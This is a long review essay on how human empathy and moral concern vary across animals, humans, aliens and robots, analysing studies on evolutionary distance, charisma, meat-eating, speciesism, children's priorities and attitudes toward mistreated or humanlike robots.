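People usually know dogs and cats well but are more closely related to monkeys, which they rarely meet. *The Relation of Clade-Specific Biophilia to the Construct of Animality* (2023) calls familiar animals such as dogs and cats "kith" and closely related animals such as primates "kin". The study asked undergraduates about their empathy for three groups: kith and kin together, farm animals (cows, pigs, sheep and goats), and wild animals (catfish, carp, snakes and spiders). It also measured how strongly each student was drawn to animals in general.

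Students who were more attracted to animals in general had more empathy for all three groups. The correlation was strongest for kith and kin, weaker for farm animals and weakest for wild animals. A love of animals therefore seems to apply much more to some animals than to others.

The researchers put dogs, cats and primates into one group, so the result can't show whether familiarity or kinship matters more. The contrast with farm animals is a little more useful, since cows and pigs are as distantly related to us as dogs and cats are, but the primates in the first group confound that comparison too. The "wild" group has a similar problem because it contains no wild mammals or birds, so its animals are both unfamiliar and distantly related to us.

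A fairer test would compare a familiar animal with an unfamiliar one at the same evolutionary distance from humans, such as a dog and a tapir, and then add an unfamiliar primate such as a loris. If familiarity mattered more than distance, people would empathise far more with the dog than with the other two, and little more with the loris than with the tapir. Shapiro and Church's *Familiarity And The Animal Mind* summarises a study that did part of this. Its researchers asked 200 people, some of whom lived with animals, which of 14 emotions they attributed to dogs, horses and rodents. The answers varied with the species and with how familiar people were with it. But people choose which animals to live with, and someone who already believes that rats feel affection is more likely to keep one.

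### Charisma and conservation money

Albert, Luque and Courchamp (2018), in *The twenty most charismatic species*, tried to establish which animals appeal most widely to the Western public. They asked people in two surveys to name the ten animals they found most charismatic. They then counted the wild animals on the home pages of zoos in the world's 100 largest cities, and on the posters of Disney and Pixar films. They combined these four sources into a single ranking.

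The tiger ranked first among the 20 animals, followed by the lion and the elephant. Eighteen are mammals, as the empathy gradient would predict, and the other two are the great white shark and the crocodile. But the mammals' ranking doesn't follow how closely they are related to us. The only primates, the gorilla and the chimpanzee, rank below the giraffe and the polar bear, which are far more distant relatives.

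The researchers also asked people to describe their choices with up to six labels: rare, endangered, beautiful, cute, impressive and dangerous. People mostly picked beautiful, impressive or endangered. Likeness to humans wasn't one of the options, so the answers can't show whether it influenced people's choices.

Size, beauty, fame and likeness to humans are hard to separate because many popular animals have all four. An elephant is huge, appears in many children's books, and cares for its young for years. The best evidence on size and beauty comes from comparisons within a single group, such as birds, whose members are all at the same evolutionary distance from us. Miralles and colleagues cite studies of North American birds and of the mammals in Prague Zoo as evidence that people prefer larger vertebrates. Kinship can't explain a preference for a large bird over a small one.

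Stokes (2007) similarly studied beauty by measuring how much space popular books gave to different penguin species. These species are similar in shape and way of life, and about equally humanlike. Those with more red, orange or yellow on their bodies tended to get more space, but editors may have had better photographs of some species than of others.

The effect of media exposure is harder to isolate because exposure both increases popularity and results from it. The 2018 ranking uses film posters as a measure of charisma, so appearing in films raises an animal's rank. Exposure may also reduce people's concern. In a second paper from 2018, Courchamp and colleagues asked French volunteers to record each time they saw one of the most charismatic animals in advertisements, on products or on screen. The volunteers saw an average of more than four lions a day. The researchers argue that animals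 people see everywhere don't seem to be in danger, so the public may like lions very much without realising how few are left.

Conservation funding seems to depend more on a species' appeal than on its need. Miralles and colleagues report that even scientific research on biodiversity is biased towards the groups that society prefers. They cite Colléony and colleagues (2017), who concluded in their subtitle that "animal charisma trumps endangered status". Metrick and Weitzman (1996) examined American government agencies' reported spending on individual endangered species and found that more than half of the money went to ten species. Agencies spent more on larger animals and, if anything, less on the species at greater risk.

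Budgets are an imperfect measure of sympathy, because a grizzly bear needs much more land than a salamander, and a species may attract spending because it lives where someone wants to build a dam or a road. But the cost of land does not explain why species in greater danger of extinction receive less. Charisma can also help other species, since protecting a tiger's forest protects whatever else lives there.

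### The tick, the oak and the great white shark

The tick had the lowest compassion score of the 52 species in the photograph survey, well below the plants, the mushroom and the other low-scoring animals. People spared it in about 8 per cent of its pairings.

Miralles and colleagues are tempted to interpret the tick's low score as antipathy and not just a lack of compassion. The method supports this interpretation, because participants who felt nothing for either the tick or a mushroom would have had to guess, and would have chosen the tick in about half of those pairs. The tick scored clearly below every other unloved organism, by more than chance would explain, which suggests that many people were choosing against it.

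A threat to humans is not enough to make people want an animal dead. Miralles and colleagues point out that the great white shark can kill people, yet its compassion score was high for an animal so distantly related to us and so hard to empathize with. The fact that ticks are parasites and carry disease may therefore not fully explain why people want them dead.

Sharks and ticks may have scored so differently because they threaten people in different ways. A shark is frightening, but few people ever meet one, and they can avoid it by staying out of the water and still admire it from a distance. A tick is disgusting as well as dangerous, and it feeds on people in their own gardens, so people usually kill it. The survey didn't ask about fear or disgust, so this explanation is only a guess.

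People also feel more fear and disgust toward some animals than toward others at the same evolutionary distance from us. Gerdes, Uhl and Alpers (2009) showed students pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and wasps, and butterflies and moths. Spiders aroused the most fear and disgust, although bees and wasps sting far more people than spiders bite. Bradshaw and Paul note that other researchers attribute phobias of snakes and spiders to genes and culture evolving together. On that account, people learn these fears unusually easily because venomous animals threatened their ancestors. This explanation fits snakes better than spiders, since very few spiders can seriously harm a human.

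The oak is an exception in the opposite direction, because people spared it much more often than other plants. Miralles and colleagues offer several possible reasons: trees are imposing, slow-growing and long-lived, their upright shape vaguely recalls a human figure, and they carry symbolic meaning. They also note that the oak and the shark are both large.

Size can't be the whole explanation for the oak, because the question asked whose life to spare, and the lives were very unequal. Participants might have chosen to spare the oak without feeling anything for it. Some might have reasoned that the tree had taken a century to grow and the beetle would be dead by autumn anyway. Others might have thought of the birds and insects that live in an oak.

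### Animals people eat

People who are fond of animals but eat meat have a motive to believe that the animals they eat have limited mental abilities. *Don't Mind Meat?*, a 2012 paper by Bastian, Loughnan and two colleagues, reports three studies of this motive. In the first, people rated the mental abilities of 32 animals and said how willing they would be to eat them. They tended to give lower mental ratings to the animals they considered more edible.

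A correlation like this could arise because people prefer to eat animals they already think of as mindless. The second study addressed this by varying the animal's fate. Meat-eaters saw a cow or a sheep and read either that it would graze in a field or that it would be sent to an abattoir and become meat. They attributed less mind to the animal when it was going to become food. In the third study, people who expected to eat meat within a few minutes attributed less mind to the animal it came from than people who expected to eat fruit did.

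Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told participants about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, an animal they had no firm opinions about. Only some participants read that local people ate it. Those participants believed it was less able to suffer and showed less moral concern for it. Reading only that people killed the animal didn't have this effect. The participants weren't going to eat a tree kangaroo, so they had little to feel guilty about. Simply classing an animal as food seems to lower people's estimate of its mind.

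Memory may help keep these beliefs in place. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* tested what people recalled after reading a text about a dog or a pig. For dogs, people recalled an average of 2.83 facts that suggested a mind and 2.44 that didn't. For pigs, the averages were 2.62 and 2.66. People favoured signs of intelligence only when recalling facts about the dog. The difference was small, a little over a quarter of the typical variation between people, but many such lapses could leave someone with a poor opinion of pigs even after years of reading how clever they are.

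Believing that an animal suffers may well raise people's concern for it, but in these experiments people's use of the animal came first and lowered that belief. This helps explain why pigs fare worse than dogs in the sinking-boat study, but not why rats do badly, since hardly any Americans or Europeans eat rats. Rats more likely do badly because people find them disgusting and associate them with disease.

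### How much distance explains

The curve fitted by Miralles and colleagues accounts for an estimated 90% or so of the variation between species in empathy scores, and roughly 70% in compassion scores. They don't report these shares, which are estimated here from their published test statistics. The share may be lower for compassion because size, disgust and ideas about what deserves to live have a stronger effect on which species people would save than on which they feel they understand.

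Both shares would probably be lower for animals people encounter every day. The researchers left out domestic animals, avoided famous ones and included organisms as remote as seaweed, which makes distance seem to matter more. The effect was much weaker in Batt's study of drawings of 40 wild species, where distance accounted for only a little over a third of the variation in how much her students liked them. Distance can't explain why people feel differently about dogs, pigs and cows, which are equally distant from humans, and it wrongly predicts that people will prefer rats, which are closer relatives.

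Size and familiarity may explain part of the nine tenths attributed to evolutionary distance, because both are equally hard to separate from kinship. The largest land animals are mammals, for example, and most invertebrates are small.

None of the studies described here measured all of these factors for the same animals and the same people. To separate the factors, researchers would need to study pets, livestock, pests and little-known wild species from each branch of the family tree, with independent ratings of how humanlike, large, beautiful, familiar, disgusting and edible each one is. For now, evolutionary distance is useful for predicting whether people will feel they understand a mammal better than a fish or a worm, but not for predicting which mammals they will keep as pets and which they will eat.

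## Whether concern falls gradually or drops at the human boundary

Most people who treat a dog and a pig very differently would still put a human ahead of both. Humans may simply be at the top of the empathy gradient, with concern falling gradually as beings become less like us and no special drop at the species boundary. Alternatively, people may give humans a large extra priority that likeness doesn't explain. Concern would then drop sharply between humans and all other species, even if it declined gradually among those species.

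A simple sum separates the two possibilities:

concern for a being = *a* × its likeness to humans + *b* (only if it is human)

If concern only falls gradually as beings become less like us, *b* is zero. If it drops sharply at the human boundary, *b* is large, and *a* may be large too. Comparing ordinary humans with ordinary animals can't separate *a* from *b*, because the humans are both more humanlike and members of our species. Researchers have to compare a human with an equally humanlike non-human, which they usually have to invent.

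### No break in the photograph survey

Miralles and colleagues report no break in people's empathy at any of four boundaries that matter in ethics. Humanists and the Abrahamic religions separate humans from other organisms, people who eat fish but not meat separate fish from land vertebrates, many welfare laws separate vertebrates from invertebrates, and vegans separate animals from plants. The researchers conclude that we sort beings into opposed groups when we apply our values, but perceive the features we share with them by degree.

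The researchers fitted a smooth curve and a bent line to the scores, neither of which can contain a jump, so the claim about a sudden drop seems to rest on how the scores look. It is fairly clear that they don't drop at the human boundary, because the great apes scored about as high as humans.

The compassion question, which asked whose life to spare, is a harder test of the idea that concern falls gradually. Humans were one of the 52 species and would have scored 1 if everyone had put human life first, but no species scored above 0.79. Participants therefore passed over the human in at least a fifth of the pairs that included one, even though the alternatives included scallops, seaweed and a mushroom. A smaller drop at the human boundary is still possible, because humans could have scored well above the other apes without exceeding 0.79.

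### Equal minds, different species

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) found a much stronger preference for humans in *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans online for six experiments and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed their checks. They tested whether people put humans first because humans have more advanced minds or simply because they are human. Philosophers call the second attitude speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species.

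In one experiment, 250 people read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans with the same mental abilities and the same capacity for pain. A human and a chimpanzee had a fatal disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. When both had the higher of two levels of ability, 78 per cent favoured the human, 19 per cent thought either choice equally right and 3 per cent favoured the chimpanzee. When only the chimpanzee had the higher level, 66 per cent still favoured the human. The researchers had already removed people who rated the chimpanzees' minds below those of the matching humans, so disbelief in the animals' abilities doesn't easily explain the result.

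Another 253 people imagined chimpanzees that were as intelligent as humans or more intelligent. They favoured the human 70 per cent of the time when the two were equally intelligent. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, 53 per cent favoured the human and 29 per cent the chimpanzee. Greater intelligence in the chimpanzee weakened the preference for humans but didn't eliminate it.

Some philosophers argue that an individual deserves the moral standing of a typical member of its species, whatever its own abilities. To test whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. They told some participants that Atlans typically had minds as advanced as ours, and told others that Atlans typically had basic minds. In the first group, 55 per cent favoured humans over Atlans, compared with 60 per cent in the second, which was not a significant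 difference. In a third group, 85 per cent favoured humans over monkeys.

An Atlan shares no ancestor with us, so if concern depended on kinship, people should have cared more about monkeys. A later experiment with 249 people counts against the explanation that Atlans seemed more humanlike. Participants gave Atlans and monkeys almost the same marks out of 100 for similarity to humans (45 and 46) and for mental capacity (43 and 40). Yet 57 per cent were willing to harm a monkey to help a human, compared with 35 per cent for an Atlan. The main difference in how they saw the two was that they thought of monkeys much more as animals. The researchers suspect a specific bias against animals, but they call the idea exploratory, partly because a brilliant monkey may be harder to imagine than a brilliant alien.

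The chimpanzee experiments don't rule out the view that concern falls only gradually, with no drop at the human boundary. The researchers made the chimpanzee's mind equal to a human's but left it with a chimpanzee's face and hands, so some of the remaining preference for humans could come from physical likeness. A better test would use a non-human that nobody could tell from a human without being told.

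Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) found in *The moral standing of animals* that people value some species less even after accounting for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. Their measure of this tendency, called speciesism, predicted donations, time spent helping animals and food choices.

### Loyalty or superiority

People may put humans first out of loyalty, as a parent saves her own child first without thinking that other children matter less. Or they may think humans are worth more from anyone's point of view. Caviola and colleagues separated these two explanations by changing who did the rescuing.

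In one version, a single rescuer could take food to either trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees of similar ability. When people had to pick one group, 79 per cent said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60 per cent said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Most people therefore accepted loyalty to one's own species in both cases, but more people accepted it for the human rescuer.

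A version with aliens gives less support to the idea of human superiority. When an alien called an Atlan had to choose between saving a human and a member of another, equally intelligent alien species, 72 per cent of people said it should flip a coin and only 18 per cent said it should save the human. Loyalty can also work against humans, as when people would save their own pet before a stranger.

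### Children and the human priority

Young children put humans first less often than adults do, which suggests that the adult preference may not be a basic instinct. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks and Caviola, 2021), the sinking-boat study that Young describes, compared 207 children aged five to nine with 222 American adults. Most adults saved a person over a dog, but only 35 per cent of the children did, while 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between a person and a pig, 57 per cent of the children saved the person.

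With 100 dogs in the other boat, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, but 61 per cent of the adults saved the one person. The paper's abstract says almost all adults did, which overstates the result for dogs. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent and sentient humans, dogs and pigs are, so beliefs about minds don't explain the gap. In a smaller repeat, 61 children and 64 adults said what a man who always does the right thing would do. The pattern was similar, so the children's answers probably didn't just reflect which animals they liked.

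Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, varied species and intelligence separately. They tested 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain, with all the children aged six to ten. Everyone heard a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys really smart and others much less so, without changing how much they could feel. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said they couldn't decide.

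The table shows the person's lead in percentage points, which is the share of participants who saved the person minus the share who saved the monkey. A negative number means more participants saved the monkey.

| Person and monkey in danger | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person, less smart monkey | 77 | −12 | 71 | 27 |
| Smart person, equally smart monkey | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
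| Less smart person, equally less smart monkey | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
| Less smart person, smart monkey | 16 | −5 | 16 | −19 |
| Smart person, even smarter monkey | 20 | −41 | 9 | −45 |

Species mattered more than intelligence to adults in both countries, but not overwhelmingly more. When the person and the monkey were equally intelligent, adults favoured the person by about 60 points, and children by far less. When both individuals were human, American adults favoured the more intelligent one by 50 points and Spanish adults by 37.

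A larger number of animals could also outweigh the preference for humans. Spanish adults favored one smart person over five less smart monkeys by 15 points, but when all six were smart, they favored the monkeys by 16. They gave humans much less priority than the Americans who saved one person over 100 dogs. The animals and recruitment methods differed, so nationality may not be the reason, but the size of the drop at the human boundary evidently varies a great deal between experiments.

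Inattention could explain part of the children's apparent impartiality, because random answers would produce a lead near zero. Their preference of more than 40 points for the smartest monkey is too large to come from random answers, although some children may have just liked the idea of a genius monkey.

Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn from society to prioritise humans strongly over animals, perhaps in adolescence, as they discover how adults use animals. They found no significant change between ages five and nine, but they didn't test adolescents. In an earlier study cited in *Becoming Speciesist*, five-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their concern, while ten-year-olds put more humans there. The change may therefore begin before adolescence, at least in the Western countries studied.

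### Koalas with and without competition

The koala experiments by Cameron and colleagues, reported in *Empathic choices for animals versus humans* (2022), tested whether people would choose to share another being's feelings, and involved no rescue. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* describes the first experiment, in which about 200 people repeatedly chose between pictures of a person and a koala. In 20 trials, they had to feel what the chosen individual felt and write three words about its emotions, while in another 20 they only had to describe its appearance.

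Participants chose the koala in 33 per cent of the feeling trials and in 28 per cent of the trials where they only had to describe it. Their preference for people was therefore not specific to empathy, and may partly have been a preference for looking at human faces.

Two further groups, of 192 and 197 people according to Earth.com's *Do humans empathize more with people or other animals?*, saw one individual at a time and chose whether to empathize with it or describe it. They chose empathy in about half of the koala trials and 42 per cent of the human trials. They didn't avoid empathizing with the koala, but they didn't clearly prefer it, a weaker result than Discover Magazine suggests.

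Effort may explain some of this. Participants found the tasks more mentally demanding with koalas than with people when the two competed. When each appeared alone, participants found empathy more demanding than description, especially with people. A related conference poster, *Choosing to Empathize with Animals* (Guerriero, Swim and colleagues, 2022), reports that people chose empathy more often for animals they considered competent, and that the perceived difficulty of the task explained the effect.

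Competition clearly changed people's choices, but the koala results aren't good evidence that concern drops at the human boundary. A gradual fall could produce both these results and those of the photograph survey. People chose the human in two thirds of trials, which is no stronger a preference than in the survey, where about three quarters of non-autistic adults felt they understood a human better than another mammal.

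### How both can be true

People can have feelings that vary by degree and still follow a rule that human life comes first. A woman can say she feels she understands a gorilla better than a human stranger without wronging anyone, but if she lets the stranger drown to save the gorilla, she breaks a rule that most adults around her accept. Researchers can therefore find a gradual decline when they ask people whose feelings they understand, and a sharp drop at the human boundary when they ask whom people should save.

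Caviola and Capraro offer some evidence that concern drops at the human boundary rather than falling gradually. In their experiments, people prioritized humans over animals less strongly when they thought emotionally than when they deliberated. The researchers suggest that, on reflection, people give humans a higher moral status than animals but give dogs, chimpanzees, elephants and pigs roughly equal status.

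Children's answers also suggest that understanding and priority are separate. In the photograph test, only the children ranked humans first for understanding, yet in the boat studies adults gave humans much more priority than children did. This contrast is only suggestive because different children took the two tests and the photograph test included no dogs or pigs.

But asking whom to save didn't produce a large drop at the human boundary in the photograph survey's compassion scores. Those participants had chosen to take a survey about other forms of life, and they saw an unnamed stranger's face, whereas the American adults read the word "person". Some may also have thought that losing one human matters less than losing one member of a rare species. Nobody has tested these explanations by asking the same people both questions about the same pairs.

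### What follows for a being outside the species

If concern only falls gradually, a non-human can receive as much concern as a human by being similar enough to one. If concern also drops at the human boundary, a more humanlike or intelligent non-human will receive more concern than other non-humans, but people will still favor an equally capable human when only one can be helped. Greater numbers or much greater intelligence can sometimes make up for this drop.

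People who put humans first out of loyalty should accept that another intelligent species may put its own members first, while people who think humans are worth more should expect that species to put humans first too. The comparison of monkeys with Atlans suggests that people may also care less about an outsider if they class it as an animal, even when they consider it no less humanlike.

An outsider may also lack protections that humans have. Caviola (2020) quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five because animals, unlike humans, have no claim not to be killed. On this view, an animal's life has value, but people may end it for a greater benefit.

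The drop at the human boundary may have little effect when people don't have to choose between humans and animals. Participants in the koala study were as willing to share an animal's feelings as to describe its appearance when no human was competing for their attention. But in Penn State's *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?*, Cameron suggests that people may side with humans if they think a piece of land must serve either people or animals. A nonhuman being could therefore receive much sympathy and still lose it when its needs conflict with ours.

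## How much empathy people feel for robots compared with animals

Robots belong to no species, their makers can give them almost any shape, and many people doubt that they feel anything. Few researchers have asked the same people about both robots and animals, and most of those who did measured beliefs about minds or moral attitudes instead of empathy. Other experiments compare robots only with each other or with humans.

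### Able to act but not to feel

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked website visitors to compare 13 characters. These included a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee and Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears and lips. The rest were humans of various ages and conditions, a dead woman and God. In each of the 2,399 completed surveys, a person compared all 78 possible pairs on one question, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

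The researchers then checked which of 18 mental capacities rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found two groups. They called the first "experience", the capacity to feel, which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, "agency", is the capacity to act, which includes self-control, planning, memory and morality. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent. The paper plots the characters on a chart but doesn't print their scores. Kismet is low on experience, below the frog, which is below the dog and the chimpanzee.

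The two capacities matter for different moral judgments. People said they would find it most painful to harm the characters they rated high on experience (a correlation of .85, compared with .26 for agency). They thought the characters they rated high on agency most deserved punishment for causing a death (.82, compared with .22 for experience). If people think a robot can plan but not suffer, they may blame it for an accident and still feel little reluctance to damage it. These correlations are rough because the survey covered only 13 characters, but other researchers have since repeated it successfully.

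Kismet is a poor guide to what people think of machines now, because it couldn't hold a conversation. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 1,099 American adults, chosen to match the national population. Of these, 17 per cent believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent did not, and 38 per cent weren't sure. So a sizeable minority of Americans no longer assume that a machine has no feelings to empathize with.

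### Asking the same people about both

*What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a direct comparison of empathy. In the study, 163 Italian students watched seven two-second clips in which a person pushed, kicked or threw something. The victims were a man, a cat, a two-legged robot (Atlas), a four-legged robot built like a dog (Spot), a wheeled machine, a smartphone and a Rubik's cube. After each clip, the students said how sorry they felt for the victim, how they themselves felt, and how they imagined the victim felt.

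Mattiassi and colleagues expected people to feel more empathy for the man and the cat than for any robot, because the 2007 survey had found that people attribute feelings to humans and pets but hardly any to robots. Among the robots, they expected the human-shaped and animal-shaped ones to draw the most empathy. The students' responses did differ by victim. Their own feelings didn't always match those they imagined in the victim, and the match depended partly on how familiar they were with everyday robotic devices.

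Two seconds is very little time to show a victim's reaction, and the acts weren't equivalent. Kicking a cat can hurt it, while throwing a phone may only break its screen. A student could also feel sorry about the phone because of what it cost. Even so, the study asked the same question about all seven victims, which gives a broader comparison than most studies of robots offer.

The Sentience Institute's national survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), asked 1,169 American adults whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment deserve moral consideration, and how important the welfare of each is as a social issue. Sentient AIs came last on both questions. All the differences were large and statistically significant. The kind of entity accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the answers.

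These questions were about *sentient* AIs, so respondents were supposed to assume the machines had feelings. Doubt about whether robots can feel therefore shouldn't explain the whole gap, although some people may have found the premise too far-fetched to accept. The answers about particular machines also suggest this. People's moral concern for an exact digital copy of an animal was not significantly greater than for an animal-like companion robot, even though the copy would presumably have the animal's mind.

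In the most recent survey, from late 2024, moral concern for AI averaged 2.94 in the representative sample, on an index that combines answers about different kinds of AI. It averaged 2.51 among 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Prolific group had more experience with AI, and differences in age, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only about 4 per cent of the gap. Most of the recent experiments described below recruited through Prolific, so they may understate how much concern Americans in general have for machines. The index has no equivalent for animals, so it can't show how much less concern people have for robots than for animals.

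*Extending Perspective Taking to Nonhuman Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) tested whether taking the perspective of an animal or an artificial entity improves moral attitudes towards it. Overall it had no effect in either of the two experiments, and in this respect people responded to animals and machines in the same way. Perspective taking did seem to help by raising concern and a sense of overlap with the other being, but staying objective may have had separate benefits that cancelled this out.

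### Robots with different bodies

Resemblance to humans seems to raise people's empathy for animals, and early experiments suggested that a humanlike body does the same for robots. According to Mattiassi and colleagues, Riek and colleagues showed in 2009 that people had more empathy for human-like robots than for machine-like ones.

In 2015, Suzuki and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some with a knife cutting a finger. A late part of the brain's response was larger for painful pictures of both kinds of hand. An earlier part was larger for painful pictures only when they showed human hands, though the difference between the two kinds of hand fell just short of statistical significance. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people empathize with a robot's pain, but that the process starts more weakly. The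 robot hand had fingers like ours, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to robots with claws or wheels. A knife near any finger may also be alarming in itself.

*Empathy for Inanimate Objects*, in The American Scholar, describes a 2014 brain-scan study that used a robot dinosaur called Pleo. The 14 participants responded similarly to affection toward a human and toward the dinosaur, but they showed more distress when the human was abused than when the dinosaur was. The third target of abuse was a green box. We would have learned much more about how empathy for Pleo compares with empathy for animals if the study had used a live lizard or puppy instead of the box.

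In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 201 people each watch one of three online videos of robot abuse, all about 35 seconds long. The table gives the average ratings.

| Robot | What people did to it | Humanness | Viewers' anger | Viewers' guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged "spider" | Broke off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | Kicked and pushed it over | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
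| Humanoid (Unitree G1) | Hit, shoved and taunted it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Viewers were clearly angrier on behalf of the two-legged robot than the spider. They also found the two-legged robot the eeriest of the three, which fits the "uncanny valley", the idea that things that look almost human make people uneasy. This unease didn't reduce their anger on its behalf, and software that reads facial expressions detected the most anger in people who watched the two-legged robot.

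None of the three robots was dog-like. Yang and colleagues call the Unitree robot four-legged when they discuss viewers' comments, but humanoid when they describe the videos. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same 201 people, identifies it as the G1, a humanoid. The two papers therefore count as one experiment, and it can't show how empathy for a robot dog compares with empathy for a robot person.

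The spider robot's low score is better explained by how little it looks like us than by its resemblance to an animal many people fear. Viewers rated it the least eerie of the three robots, and many of their comments were about engineering, such as how many legs it could lose and still walk. One viewer did think of real animals, but with pity, comparing the scene to someone torturing a spider or crab for fun. However, eeriness isn't the same as fear of spiders, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much their participants feared spiders. If fear matters, people with a spider phobia should be less angry than everyone else, and a six-legged robot that looks more like a footstool should draw more sympathy.

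The acts in the videos also differed. Pulling legs off a machine one at a time can look like a test of how it copes with damage, while laughing at a robot and kicking it over looks like bullying. Some of the extra anger may have been about the people in the video, since many viewers remarked that someone who bullies a machine might bully a child.

Participants also said how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal. Nearly all viewers of the spider robot who had more traditional moral outlooks distinguished sharply between the two, saying that an animal feels pain and a robot doesn't. Some viewers of the other two robots compared the victim to a mistreated pet, and a few wanted robots to have the same protection as animals. These comments show that a humanlike robot can remind people of an abused animal, but without ratings they don't show that seeing the robot mistreated upsets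 people as much.

### What the robot does

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, tested 11 features of AIs at once. They gave 1,163 Americans written descriptions of two AIs whose features varied at random and asked which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices. The table shows how much more often people chose an AI that had a feature "to a great extent" than one that lacked it.

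| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Uses human language | 11 |
| Acts without human control | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | 7 |

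AIs that were intelligent to "a great extent" also scored 8 points higher than those that were "somewhat" intelligent, and people favoured AIs built for companionship over those built for business, entertainment or experiments. A human-like body added about 9 points compared with a robot-like one, so appearance matters even when people only read about it, though several kinds of behaviour mattered at least as much.

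An AI's morals affected people's concern for it about twice as much as its efforts to avoid damage. This is surprising given the animal research, where signs of feeling matter a lot and people don't expect animals to have morals. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat, and so extend concern to them only if they seem well disposed. If this explanation is right, a dangerous robot probably wouldn't receive the compassion given to the great white shark, which scored high for such a distant relative of humans without any such good behaviour. The explanation is untested. The researchers also deliberately wrote "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", because some people think a machine can't feel, so the result doesn't show that real suffering would matter less than moral behaviour.

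Every choice was between two AIs, so the percentages don't measure how wrong people think it is to harm an AI at all. None of the AIs was described as having an animal-like body, either. Ladak and colleagues cite *I saw it on YouTube* (Kuster et al.), which found that people thought it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-shaped one.

In Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, the researcher Wieringa says that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to be in distress. In an experiment the article describes, people were less inclined to hit a robot with a hammer if it came with a story about its personality and experiences.

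### Robots that can do everything humans can

Today's robots differ from people in many ways, so a lower rating for them could simply reflect what they can't do. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, tried to remove those differences. In several of their six experiments, they showed all participants the same sort of photograph of a real person but told some of them it was an advanced humanoid robot. In the third experiment, they also said that such robots would be indistinguishable from humans and able to do everything human employees can do. All the ratings below run from 0 to 10.

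| What participants rated | Human | The same image, labelled a robot | Existing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort interacting with it (experiment 1) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Comfort shopping at its pharmacy (experiment 2) | 9.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Consciousness and a soul (experiment 2) | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Service in a health shop (experiment 3) | 6.8 | 5.3 | not tested |
| Consciousness, soul, empathy and meaning (experiment 3) | 7.0 | 1.7 | not tested |

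The word "robot" alone lowered ratings of the person in the picture by 1.3 to 3.8 points for comfort and service, and by five to seven points for having an inner life. In a larger experiment with 610 people, service ratings fell less, by about 0.8 points. The drop was just as large when participants first rated the employee as a human and then learned that "she" was a robot.

The penalty also varied between people. Two days earlier, the 610 participants had rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". About a third scored low on this measure, and they rated the service about the same whether they thought the employee was a human or a robot, as long as they knew which from the start.

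De Freitas and colleagues think people deny robots these qualities in order to favour their own species. That may be unfair, because saying that a robot can do everything a human can describes only its behaviour, and someone can accept this and still think that consciousness needs a living body. Participants who saw the "robot" rated it as barely alive, and those ratings went along with the low ones for consciousness. Nobody has shown that they are mistaken about what consciousness needs, and even if they are, the mistake need not come from prejudice.

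The last experiment is better evidence that motives play a part. It used the method of the meat studies, in which people thought less of an animal's mind once they knew someone would eat it. All 519 participants read about a robot that was physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. Those who also read that such robots work in radioactive mines until the radiation kills them thought the robot less able to understand harm (40 out of 100, compared with 47). Their moral concern for it was also lower (35, compared with 51). Reading that the robots wear out with age had no such effect. Some participants may have been guessing about the robot's design rather than making an excuse, if they assumed that engineers wouldn't give a mining robot much awareness of danger. But that assumption fits badly with a robot whose mind is supposed to match a human's.

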